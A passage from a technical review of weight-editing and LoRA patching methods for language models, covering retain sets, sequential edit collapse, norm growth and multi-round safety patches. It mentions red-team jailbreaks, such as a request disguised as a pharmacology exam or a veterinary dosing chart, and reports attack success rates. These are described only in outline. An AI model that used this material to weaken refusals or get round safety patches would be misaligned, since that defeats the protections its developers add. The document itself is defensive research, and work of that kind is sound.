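The model's ARC-C score fell by 3 points after editing with CrispEdit. Ikram and colleagues scored each benchmark on 200 examples, so the ARC-C loss is six questions and the apparent GSM8K gain is five. Either change could be due to chance, but ARC-C fell by 3 to 6 points in all six of their main CrispEdit runs on this model, so some of the loss may be real. They claim that capabilities fell by less than 1% on average, but in that average, gains on one benchmark cancel losses on another.

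The results were worse on a smaller model. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was edited with the same 3,000 facts, its GSM8K score held, but its ARC-C score fell from 52.0 to 42.0 and its IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8.

The choice of $\gamma$ also mattered more than Ikram and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust to values as low as 0.5. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 did little harm on ZsRE, but on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, it lowered the GSM8K score to 43.5, compared with 76.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.99 protected ability on both datasets but reduced edit success with context on ZsRE to 37.8%. The ZsRE run in the table uses $\gamma = 0.7$, which had the highest success of the seven values they tried, so its 80.5% may be somewhat optimistic.

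All of these edits concern facts. Ikram and colleagues leave safety for future work, and a refusal might depend on output directions that Wikipedia text barely activates.

### Gradient projection

OGPSA constrains the training steps instead of the finished edit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a different group from the developers of Steer2Edit, designed it for safety training with refusal fine-tuning or DPO. They keep small reference datasets, each representing an ability to preserve, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each one. If the columns of $U$ are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span these reference gradients, the safety gradient $g$ becomes

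$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a safety gradient of $(-3, 4)$ and a reference gradient of $(1, 0)$. An ordinary training step moves against the safety gradient, so it would increase the first weight and raise the reference loss. OGPSA changes the safety gradient to $(0, 4)$, so the step leaves the first weight unchanged. OGPSA would also set the first entry to zero if it were $+3$, even though the ordinary step would then have lowered the reference loss.

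To first order, the projected step leaves every reference loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss at least as much as any other step of the same length that does so. As with *SAVeR$^2$*, the reference losses can still change through second-order effects. The guarantee also applies only to plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, which can turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions, so a team using one should project the step after this rescaling.

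The main experiments used 10,000 examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for safety training. The reference data came from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and HaluEval for truthfulness, and 200 examples from each were enough. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat safety | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
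| | Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| | Fine-tuning with OGPSA | 94.8 | 47.0 | 60.3 | 70.9 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 38.4 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| | Fine-tuning with OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| | DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 49.4 | 63.4 | 72.8 |

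On Llama, OGPSA recovered some ability but made the model less safe. Both effects were small with fine-tuning and larger with DPO, where OGPSA restored most of the lost instruction-following but lost 12 points on StrongREJECT. On Qwen, DPO with OGPSA was safer than DPO alone. The projection can't explain this alone, since removing part of the safety gradient never makes a step reduce the safety loss faster. OGPSA also lowered the success rate of I-GCG, an improved version of the GCG attack, on Qwen from 32% to 26% after fine-tuning and from 54% to 24% after DPO.

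Sun and colleagues summarise ten benchmarks as an average percentage gain over the original model, which exaggerates OGPSA's advantage. After fine-tuning, Llama's average gain was 31.5% with OGPSA and 20.2% without it, but the two averages are almost identical if SimpleQA is excluded. On SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, the model scored 2.9% with OGPSA and 0.7% without, and scores this low turn small differences into large percentage gains.

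Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with LoRA but did not combine them. In their experiments, LoRA did little to protect other behaviour. After fine-tuning followed by DPO, the LoRA version of Llama scored 16.8 on IFEval, compared with 43.3 for full training and 57.7 for full training with OGPSA. Although Mou and colleagues found far smaller losses with LoRA, these results show that a low rank doesn't remove the need for a constraint. Projecting the gradients of $A$ and $B$ would keep the edit low-rank, but its benefits remain untested.

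The reference gradients go out of date as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps in the DPO experiments on Qwen. The SimpleQA score was 3.35% with recomputation and 1.5% without it, which was no better than without OGPSA. The extra calculations raised fine-tuning time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

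OGPSA also protects only the average loss on each batch of reference data, so the model can get worse at some examples if it improves enough on others to keep the average the same. Two reference datasets rule out at most two of the billions of directions in which a 7-billion-parameter model's weights can change.

### Choosing the retain set

The best retain set depends partly on the model. *Moir* (2026) tests AlphaEdit with $C$ computed from either Wikipedia text or text that the model generated. The choice made little difference on OLMo2 and Llama-3. On Qwen3, scores for mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval) fell close to zero after factual edits when $C$ came from Wikipedia, but stayed near their starting levels when it came from the model's own text. Text from the model is a sensible addition because it reflects what the model produces in use, but it will miss much of what users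 give the model, such as long documents or unusual languages.

For a safety edit, the retain set especially needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. In the pharmacology example, these would include real exam questions, dosage calculations and questions about treating poisoning, in the conversation format the deployed assistant uses. The retain set also needs harmful requests that the model already refuses, so that the new edit doesn't weaken older protections. It should leave out any prompt whose answer the edit is supposed to change. With AlphaEdit, a few such prompts could put the edit's own key among the protected directions.

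The sample size needed depends on what the team wants to preserve. CrispEdit's GSM8K score was 75.0 with 100 Wikipedia samples and 57.5 with 10, so 100 were enough to preserve it. When Fang and colleagues cut their sample from 100,000 facts to 10,000, edit success on Llama-3-8B stayed above 95%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. A small sample may be enough to identify the directions behind fluent text and arithmetic, but protecting particular facts probably takes many more examples. The same may be true of protecting answers to harmless questions about particular drugs.

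Even a large retain set can underrepresent a rare ability. If one retain key in 100 has an activation of 1 along some direction and the others don't use it, the average squared activation is 0.01, which is AlphaEdit's cut-off when $C$ is an average. A language that accounts for one request in 1,000 could fall well below that cut-off. Sampling in proportion to ordinary traffic therefore gives rare uses the least protection. It is better to compute $C$ separately for each important group of inputs and combine the results with weights the team chooses. OGPSA needs separate reference gradients for the same reason. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% with helpfulness data alone and 3.35% with separate helpfulness and truthfulness gradients.

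None of these constraints protects a capability that the retain set doesn't represent, because the matrices $C$ and $G$ and the reference gradients all come from that set. Projection can make the damage to an omitted capability worse, because it moves the edit into directions that the retain set doesn't use. In the example with $C = \operatorname{diag}(9, 0)$, the smallest unconstrained edit has the row $(1, 1)$ and adds 1 to the output for the input $(0, 1)$. The projected edit has the row $(0, 2)$ and adds 2. If the input $(0, 1)$ came from a medical question in Bengali that the retain set omitted, AlphaEdit would double the side effect on it, while tests on the retain set would show no damage. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help, since the eigenvalue for that direction is already zero, so the team would have to add Bengali medical questions to the retain set.

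## What happens when computed edits are applied one after another

An edit that doesn't change the layer's outputs on the retain set can still undo an earlier edit. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output, and weights that start at zero. One edit must make the key $(1, 0)$ produce 1, and a later edit must make the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ produce −1. For simplicity, each edit is the smallest weight change that delivers its full residual.

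The first edit sets the weights to $(1, 0)$, which give 0.6 at the second key. The second residual is therefore −1.6, and the second edit adds $-1.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.96, -1.28)$. The final weights are $(0.04, -1.28)$. The second key now produces −1, but the first key produces only 0.04, so the second edit has almost completely undone the first.

Solving for both edits together gives $(1, -2)$, which satisfies both requirements. However, this solution has a larger norm, 2.24 instead of 1.28, and a larger effect on some other inputs. For example, the input $(0, 1)$ produces −2 instead of −1.28.

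The conflict gets worse as the keys become more alike. If two keys of length 1 have cosine similarity $c$ and need outputs of 1 and −1, applying the edits one after another leaves the first key with an output of $1 - c - c^2$ instead of 1. The joint solution has norm $\sqrt{2/(1-c)}$, which grows as $c$ approaches 1.

| Cosine between the keys | First key's output after editing in turn | Norm of the joint solution |
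|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | −0.85 | 6.32 |

Safety edits can easily involve pairs of prompts with similar keys. Suppose the team first edits the model to help a real pharmacology student, then edits it to refuse the exam jailbreak. If the two keys have a cosine of 0.95, the second edit pushes the student's question most of the way to a refusal. Solving for both edits together can separate the two prompts, but only with a large change to the weights. If both prompts produce the same key, no change to the edited matrix can separate them.

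Later edits in a sequence can therefore erase earlier ones, and the accumulated change can degrade the whole model. Preventing the erasure can worsen the degradation, as the larger norm of the joint solution shows. Almost all the evidence on long sequences comes from editing facts.

### The collapses reported in 2024

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact at a time and tested their knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. Most methods preserved Llama-2-7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits. PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, did little damage even after hundreds of edits. But after 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than base models, and with ROME, larger models declined more slowly than smaller ones.

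*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits cause a slow decline followed by a sudden one. When MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL, the sudden decline began after about 1,400 edits, long after the model had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases. With ROME, a single edit could disable the model. With MEMIT, the edit that seemed to trigger the collapse did not cause it when applied first, so the cause was the state in which earlier edits had left the model. A team therefore can't establish that a new edit is safe by testing it only on the original model.

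### How growing weights damage the whole model

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the wider damage in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the model predicts the next token from that total. If a few matrices grow much larger than the rest, their outputs dominate the total and the other layers have little effect on the prediction.

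Inserting 10,000 facts into layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, 100 at a time, roughly doubled the norms of the edited matrices with AlphaEdit and increased them more than tenfold with MEMIT. Before editing, layer 8's feed-forward output accounted for about 1% of the summed norms of all the layers' outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The combined share of the five edited layers reached 85% with MEMIT.

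Part of the problem starts in the search for values, which tends to go too far. The unedited model gave facts it already knew an average probability of 49%. It gave edited facts 77% after MEMIT and 99% after EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches. Gupta and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one. They also penalise the size of the weight change, which in the soft edit's formula means adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $C$. These are the results on Llama-3-8B after all 10,000 edits:

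| Method | New fact preferred to old (%) | Neighbouring facts still right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 50.3 |
| With the size penalty | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| With both | 88.8 | 60.1 |

MEMIT's 49.7% is about what random guessing between two options would give. With both changes, average performance on six language tasks stayed close to the original model's. Limiting weight growth removed much of the damage, which is stronger evidence that the growth causes the damage than the growth curves alone. However, the size penalty helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less. Early stopping may also suit facts better than refusals, because a refusal that is only just the most likely answer leaves little margin against a jailbreak designed to make it less likely.

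### Three ways to add the next edit

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between methods to how each new edit treats earlier ones. Let $k_t$ and $r_t$ be the key and residual of edit $t$, and let $C$ already include the weight on the retain set. A history-agnostic update applies the soft edit's formula each time and ignores earlier edits.

A history-regularised update adds the keys of all earlier edits to the retained ones, so that the new edit disturbs them less:

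$$\Delta W_t = r_t k_t^\top \Big(C + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

A batch-equivalent update produces the same weights, after every edit, as solving for all the edits so far in one batch.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far each kind of update can raise the Frobenius norm of the weights after $t$ edits:

| Update | Largest possible increase in the norm | Growth |
|---|---|---|
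| History-agnostic | $C_r t / (2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ | Linear |
| History-regularised | $C_r C_k (1 + \log t)/\alpha$ | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | $C_r C_k/\alpha$ | Constant |

Here $C_r$ is the length of the longest residual, $C_k$ is the length of the longest key, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, and $\alpha$ is the smallest average squared activation of the keys along any direction.

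A layer with a single weight shows where the three rates come from. Let every key, every residual and $C$ equal 1. The history-agnostic update adds ½ at each edit. The history-regularised update adds $1/(t+1)$ at edit $t$, because the sum of past keys in the denominator keeps growing. After $t$ edits, the batch-equivalent weight is $t/(t+1)$.

| Number of edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
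|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

These are worst cases, and they depend on where the targets come from. A sequential editor normally measures the residual on the current model. A weight of 50 already outputs 50 at this key, so a new residual of 1 means the target has moved to 51. The batch-equivalent update measures every residual from the original weights, so a residual of 1 always means the same target.

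A realistic worry is that the new values can grow if the editor searches for each one on a model whose outputs have already grown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $C_r$ and $C_k$ can rise with the weights, so norms can explode near a collapse without contradicting the theorem.

### The batch-equivalent update step by step

The method keeps two running sums for each edited matrix: $M$, which starts at $C$, and $N$, which starts at zero. For each new edit, the editor does the following:

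1. Run the prompt through the original model to obtain the key $k$, and search there for the desired value $v$. The residual is $r = v - W_0k$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix.
2. Add $kk^\top$ to $M$.
3. Add $rk^\top$ to $N$.
4. Set the weights to $W_0 + NM^{-1}$.

The last step is the soft edit's formula for many keys, so the result matches a single batch by construction. The same weights also follow from the previous ones. If $\Delta_j$ is the total change after $j$ edits, then $N_j = \Delta_jM_j$ and $M_j = M_{j+1} - kk^\top$. Substituting these gives

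$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + (r - \Delta_j k)\,k^\top M_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $r - \Delta_jk$ is the part of the residual that remains after the earlier edits. Algebraically, this is the history-regularised update with the residual measured on the current weights. It matches the batch solution because the keys and desired values come from the original model and stay fixed.

With the two conflicting keys from the start of this section and $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the first edit gives the weights $(0.5, 0)$. The output at the second key is then 0.3, which is 1.3 above its target. The second update moves the weights to about $(0.29, -0.57)$, giving outputs of 0.29 at the first key and −0.29 at the second. Both outputs miss their targets by the same amount, and the shortfall is large because this $C$ strongly protects the retain set. The history-agnostic update would give 0.11 and −0.35,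 favouring the more recent edit.

The batch-equivalent result doesn't depend on the order of the edits, which can be a drawback when a policy changes. If the same key first needs an output of 1 and later −1, the joint solution gives 0. The team has to remove the old pair from both sums before adding the new one.

#### Storage and rounding

In Llama-3-8B, $M$ is 14,336 by 14,336 and takes about 0.8 GB in 32-bit precision. $N$ and $W_0$ take about 0.2 GB each. These sizes don't grow with the number of edits. Other methods already store $C$, which is as large as $M$, so the extra memory is modest. To remove an old pair from the sums, the team must also keep each edit's key and residual, which take about 74 KB per edit for each matrix.

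The recursive form is faster but less accurate. It can update the inverse of $M$ instead of recomputing it, and Liu and colleagues completed 10,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B this way in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. But rounding errors accumulate, and after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the fully recursive version had a success rate of 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the batch solution. Recomputing the inverse each time but still updating the weights recursively gave 88.2%. Calculating the weights afresh from $W_0$, $M$ and $N$ matched the batch result.

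Inverting the matrices for five layers takes about three seconds per edit, or about eight hours over 10,000 edits. But a team issuing a few safety edits a month has no reason to accept the rounding errors just to save three seconds on each.

### Ten thousand single edits to Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues applied the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT to layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B, one CounterFact edit at a time:

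| | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success (%) | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Success on paraphrases (%) | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Locality (%) | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Norm of layer 4's edited matrix | 170 | 193 | 212 |
| Norm of layer 8's edited matrix | 191 | 202 | 214 |

An edit counts as successful here if the new answer is the model's most likely output, which is a stricter test than being more likely than the old answer. The model kept most of its edits and nearly all of its MMLU score. The MMLU scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so the two-point drop may represent a difference of only about four questions.

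Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which the original answer is still the most likely output. It was already low after 1,000 edits, but without a score for the unedited model, we can't tell how much those edits lowered it. The score may be low partly because the test is hard. On Llama-3-8B, SERAC, which leaves the weights unchanged, scored only 21.6%, and the batch-equivalent form of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits. That difference is small, but Qwen3-8B may have lost more.

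Layer 4's norm rose by a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits and was still rising at the end, by about 3 per thousand edits. Layers 5 to 7 grew much less. Results on ZsRE were similar. Success fell from 94.8% to 90.9%, locality from 38.2% to 37.2%, and MMLU from 73.5% to 70.5%.

The other updates failed sooner, with history-agnostic editors typically degrading within a few hundred edits and history-regularised ones after several thousand. With the history-regularised form of MEMIT, the weight norm surged at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and general ability fell. HSE, a strong competing method that also accounts for earlier edits, had a success rate of 64.6% after 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 96.4% for the batch-equivalent editor. On ZsRE, both scored about 98%.

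Keeping edits outside the weights avoids this accumulation but can make them too narrow. GRACE stores a key for each edit and replaces the layer's activation when a new input matches that key. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 100% of the original prompts but only 13.8% of paraphrases, while the batch-equivalent form of AlphaEdit succeeded on 92.5% and 71.4%. A safety edit that behaved like GRACE would block the red team's exact prompt but miss most rewordings.

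### Where the guarantee stops

The logarithmic and constant bounds need the edits' keys to cover every input direction. Each key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so ten thousand keys can't do this, let alone a few hundred safety edits. For shorter sequences, the reasoning behind the linear bound still limits the total batch-equivalent change to $C_r\sqrt{t}/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$, which keeps growing with $t$ but more slowly than linearly.

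The match with the batch solution also requires a single edited layer, or several layers with independent targets. Standard MEMIT edits one layer and then recalculates the keys and residuals for the next, so each layer's edit depends on the ones before it. Liu and colleagues tested their update in this setting, with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B:

| Method | CounterFact success (%) | ZsRE success (%) |
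|---|---|---|
| All edits in one batch | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| In sequence, desired values from the original model | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| In sequence, desired values from the current model | 93.8 | 98.3 |

Taking the values from the current model did better than the batch solution, although it abandons the fixed targets that the theorem assumes. The batch solution is optimal only for the given keys and values, which may not be the best ones. Editing methods usually search for each value separately, so two values can be hard to satisfy together, especially when several edits concern the same subject. The same problem can arise for refusals when harmful and harmless requests concern the same drug. A batch-equivalent update splits the error between them, so the model may not respond as intended to either kind of request.

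No one has yet run the batch-equivalent update on a sequence of refusal edits. Its algebra doesn't depend on what the values represent, so these edits should add up in the same way as other edits, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will then refuse reliably.

### Why trimming each edit helps only briefly

A simpler approach is to compute each edit as usual and then remove part of it. RECT sets the edit's smallest entries to zero, and AdaEdit drops the components with the smallest singular values. SPHERE, introduced in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), applies a projection meant to keep the neurons' weight vectors evenly spread.

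Trimming every history-agnostic edit by half makes the worst-case growth half as fast, but the growth is still linear because the steps add up in the same way. Trimming also weakens the new edit. In the opening example, halving the second edit gives the weights $(0.52, -0.64)$. The first key then produces 0.52 instead of 0.04, but the second produces −0.2 instead of −1. A calculation that included the first key could have protected it while keeping more of the second edit.

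Liu and colleagues applied RECT, AdaEdit, SPHERE and a similar method, PRUNE, to the history-agnostic form of AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. All four delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. Trimming also added little to the history-regularised form. A few hundred edits might be all that a safety team needs, but a team that can store the earlier keys gains more by using them in the calculation.

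### Normalising each edit with running statistics

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different way to keep long sequences of edits stable. For each edit, the editor computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which gives the direction in which the output should change. It subtracts the running average of these gradients over all edits so far and divides by their running spread. Subtracting the average removes the part that all the edits share, which would otherwise accumulate, and dividing by the spread keeps the steps at a similar size. The editor then finds the weight change by solving a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the change.

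Their own version, StableEdit, also runs warm-up edits to initialise the statistics and corrects for correlations between the gradient's entries. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in steps of 100, it had a success rate of 90.6% on ZsRE and 97.9% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. AlphaEdit reached 86.1% on ZsRE but only 6.4% on FEVER, and MEMIT was close to zero on both. StableEdit's scores on five language-understanding tasks stayed near the unedited model's for up to 30,000 edits.

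When Ma and colleagues removed the normalisation in a test on Mistral-7B, success was 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. They describe this as a dramatic collapse, but the edits had almost no effect, so in that test the normalisation mainly made the steps large enough to work. Their theory assumes that all edits come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for safety fixes, since each new jailbreak may differ from the last. The method did tolerate some mismatch, as using medical facts for the warm-up changed the results by only 0.43 points on average.

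The number of separate steps may matter more than the number of edits. RLEdit trains a second network to produce edits. It had 91.1% success on ZsRE when Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 200 steps. In Liu and colleagues' test on the same model and dataset, it scored zero after 6,000 edits made one at a time. The tests differ in other ways too, but a team using this kind of editor should probably combine fixes that are ready at the same time into one step.

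### DynEdit and long answers

*DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "sequential" in another sense. It divides one long target answer into overlapping windows and finds a change to the model's activations for each window in turn, keeping the earlier changes in place. A standard editor then converts these changes into weight edits. This could help with safety edits whose target is a careful explanation several sentences long.

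The method moves through the answer more slowly where the original model is less certain of the next token. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It also gives uncertain tokens more weight in the loss, because names, dates and other important details tend to be uncertain. On Llama-3-8B with MEMIT as the underlying editor, the method scored 80.3 on paraphrased questions for overlap with the target text (BLEU), while AnyEdit, which uses fixed windows, scored 68.0. An edit took 24 seconds, compared with 16 for AnyEdit.

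Fu and colleagues tested DynEdit on up to only about 32 accumulated edits, by which point every method had degraded, though DynEdit had degraded less. Their results therefore offer little evidence about long series of edits. In a separate test of general ability, DynEdit's MEMIT version lowered Llama-3-8B's strict IFEval score from 69.5 to 63.0 and its MMLU score by about one point. DynEdit improves the targets for one answer, and the batch-equivalent update combines edits over time, so a team could try using DynEdit's keys and values in the running sums. No one has published a test of this combination.

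### What to monitor after each edit

Several useful checks need only the stored matrices and a few forward passes:

- **Earlier edits.** Multiply the current weights by every stored key and compare the results with the intended values. This is a single matrix multiplication, and it would have exposed the drop from 1 to 0.04 in the opening example.
- **Total change.** Track the Frobenius norm of $W_t - W_0$ for each layer. The norm of $W_t$ alone can hide a large change in direction.
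- **Damage to the retain set.** Calculate $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$ for the accumulated change $\Delta = W_t - W_0$. Small amounts of damage from individual edits can add up.
- **The latest step.** Record its norm and its cosine with the previous step. Ma and colleagues found cosines close to zero in stable sequences. In the opening example the cosine is −0.6, because the second edit partly reverses the first.
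- **The edited layers' share of the output.** Measure it on ordinary text, since a rising share was part of the damage that Gupta and colleagues found.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* proposes tracking how evenly the neurons' weight vectors are spread, because swings in that measure coincided with failed edits.

No study has established a safe threshold for any of these measures. Ability did not decline on Qwen3-8B when one layer's norm rose by a quarter, and it did decline on Llama-3-8B when AlphaEdit doubled the norms, but the models and methods differ. Liu and colleagues saw the norm swing sharply from one edit to the next, especially on GPT-J, so the trend over many edits is more informative than a single reading. The surge at 6,000 edits came with the loss of ability, too late to serve as a warning, so the team still needs to run behavioural tests after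 every edit. If a measure jumps or an old edit fails, the team can return to the original weights and solve again for only the edits it still wants.

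## What happens when trained edits are stacked

Unlike computed edits, trained edits have no formula that an operator can use to solve for all of them again whenever it adds one. Suppose the pharmacology-exam patch is already in use when the red team finds a new jailbreak, this time disguised as a veterinary dosing chart. The team writes 1,000 new training examples and must decide what to do with the old patch.

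### Four policies for the next round

The simplest policy is to continue training the existing $B$ and $A$ on the new examples. The patch stays the same size, but none of the new examples train the model to keep refusing the pharmacology exam, so the update can overwrite that behaviour.

The team could instead freeze the first patch and add a second. It can train the second patch with the first in place, or train it on the original model and then add both patches. The results differ when the attacks overlap. Suppose a prompt resembles both jailbreaks and needs a push of 1 towards refusal. If the patches were trained separately, each may add the full 1, and the total of 2 could also make the model refuse similar harmless prompts. A second patch trained with the first in place adds only what is missing, but it then depends on the first.

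Another policy is to discard the old patch and train a new one from the original weights on the examples from both rounds. This is the closest trained equivalent of solving computed edits in one batch. It needs more computation because each round trains again on all the earlier examples. With 1,000 new examples per round and one epoch of training each time, 16 rounds process 136,000 examples, compared with 16,000 if the team trains only on each round's new data.

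Finally, the team could keep the patches separate and have a classifier select one for each input, so the patches never add up in the weights. However, attackers disguise jailbreaks, and if the classifier misclassifies one, the relevant patch stays off. If the classifier could recognise every attack, the operator could block those requests instead of using patches.

A rank-8 patch for all seven matrices in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 21 million parameters, or 42 MB at two bytes each. After 16 rounds, the policies compare as follows:

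| Policy | Storage | Interference | Withdrawing one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue one patch | 42 MB, or 671 MB with every checkpoint | New training can overwrite old refusals | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose all later rounds |
| Add a patch | 671 MB | Every patch acts on every input | Easy for the newest; removing an older one can upset patches trained on top of it |
| Retrain on all data | 42 MB plus the training data | All rounds compete for one patch's capacity | Drop that round's data and retrain |
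| Select per input | 671 MB plus a selector | None in the weights, but the selector can choose wrongly | Delete the patch and update the selector |

### How ranks and norms add up

Sixteen patches of rank 8 have a combined rank of at most 128, and less if they share directions. For example, two copies of the same patch have a combined rank of only 8. A server can apply all 16 as a single rank-128 adapter by multiplying each patch's $\alpha/r$ into its $B$, then placing the $B$ matrices side by side and stacking the $A$ matrices.

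The combined norm depends on how closely the edits agree. The cosine between two edits is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by both norms. If $n$ edits each have norm $s$ and every pair has cosine $c$, their sum has norm

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$$

For 100 edits of norm 0.5, this gives:

| Cosine between each pair | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the sum | 5 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 50 |

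A cosine of only 0.1 between patches makes the total more than three times as large. Safety patches may well have cosines at least that high, since they are all trained to make the model refuse. The team can check the cosine without building any large matrices, because the sum of the entrywise products of two patches is the trace of $(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)$, a product of two 8-by-8 matrices when both patches have rank 8.

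### Three rounds of jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues tested LoRA over three rounds. They split SafeEdit's 15 jailbreak techniques into three groups and introduced one group per round. They trained the LoRA models with refusal fine-tuning and the comparison models with full-parameter DPO, using only safety data for both.

| Model | Round | LoRA: WildJailbreak attack success (%) | LoRA: MMLU | LoRA: MT-Bench | DPO: WildJailbreak attack success (%) | DPO: MMLU | DPO: MT-Bench |
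|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Start | 18.30 | 54.48 | 7.43 | 18.30 | 54.48 | 7.43 |
| | 1 | 10.80 | 54.06 | 7.39 | 12.30 | 53.26 | 7.40 |
| | 2 | 5.75 | 53.54 | 7.22 | 10.70 | 52.87 | 7.48 |
| | 3 | 1.50 | 53.70 | 7.16 | 8.65 | 44.65 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Start | 40.05 | 70.43 | 7.65 | 40.05 | 70.43 | 7.65 |
| | 1 | 32.55 | 70.18 | 7.90 | 33.45 | 70.15 | 7.84 |
| | 2 | 21.70 | 70.00 | 7.65 | 22.90 | 70.17 | 7.91 |
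| | 3 | 14.55 | 69.83 | 7.63 | 21.35 | 69.75 | 7.85 |

Every LoRA round made both models safer, and neither lost a full point on MMLU. Llama's MT-Bench score fell in each of the three rounds, by 0.27 in total, though some of the fall may be noise because MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. At the same rate, the score would fall by about 1.4 points out of 10 over 16 rounds, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would continue at that rate.

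The two methods differ in both their training objective and which weights they train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. Refusal fine-tuning also stopped more jailbreaks than DPO in the single-round experiments, both with LoRA and with full training, so the objective may account for LoRA's lead. Separating the two effects would require three-round runs of DPO with LoRA and of refusal fine-tuning with full training. DPO's eight-point MMLU loss on Llama in the last round may also overstate the damage to the model's abilities. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 45.8 at the start to 47.6, so it may have stopped giving MMLU answers in the expected format.

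Mou and colleagues recommend training an additional patch in each round, but they don't state whether each round of their own test began with a new adapter or the previous one, whether they merged the patches, or whether they kept earlier examples in the training data.

The single-round results suggest that the three rounds built on one another. LoRA training on all 15 techniques at once left attack success at 0.45% on Llama and 7.80% on Qwen, compared with 1.50% and 14.55% after three rounds. If the third round had retrained from the original weights on all the data, it should have scored about the same as the single-round run, unless other settings differed. The results also favour retraining on everything, because the single-round models were safer and had similar general ability.

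Mou and colleagues chose all the attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that real attackers would keep writing new ones. They also report overall attack success rather than a score for each group of techniques, so the third round could have reopened a first-round jailbreak without the results showing it.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues give a reason to expect problems over longer sequences of edits. They take the ten output singular vectors with the largest singular values from a fine-tuned matrix and compare each with every output singular vector of the original matrix. They call a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity to any original vector is below a threshold, such as 0.5. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

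In a space with many dimensions, a vector can resemble none of the original directions even though they span the whole space. This is impossible in two dimensions, where even a vector halfway between the axes has a cosine of 0.71 with both. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector made of equal parts of every axis has a cosine of only 1/64, or 0.016, with each. An edit creates an intruder dimension when it adds a direction like this with a strength comparable to the largest original singular values.

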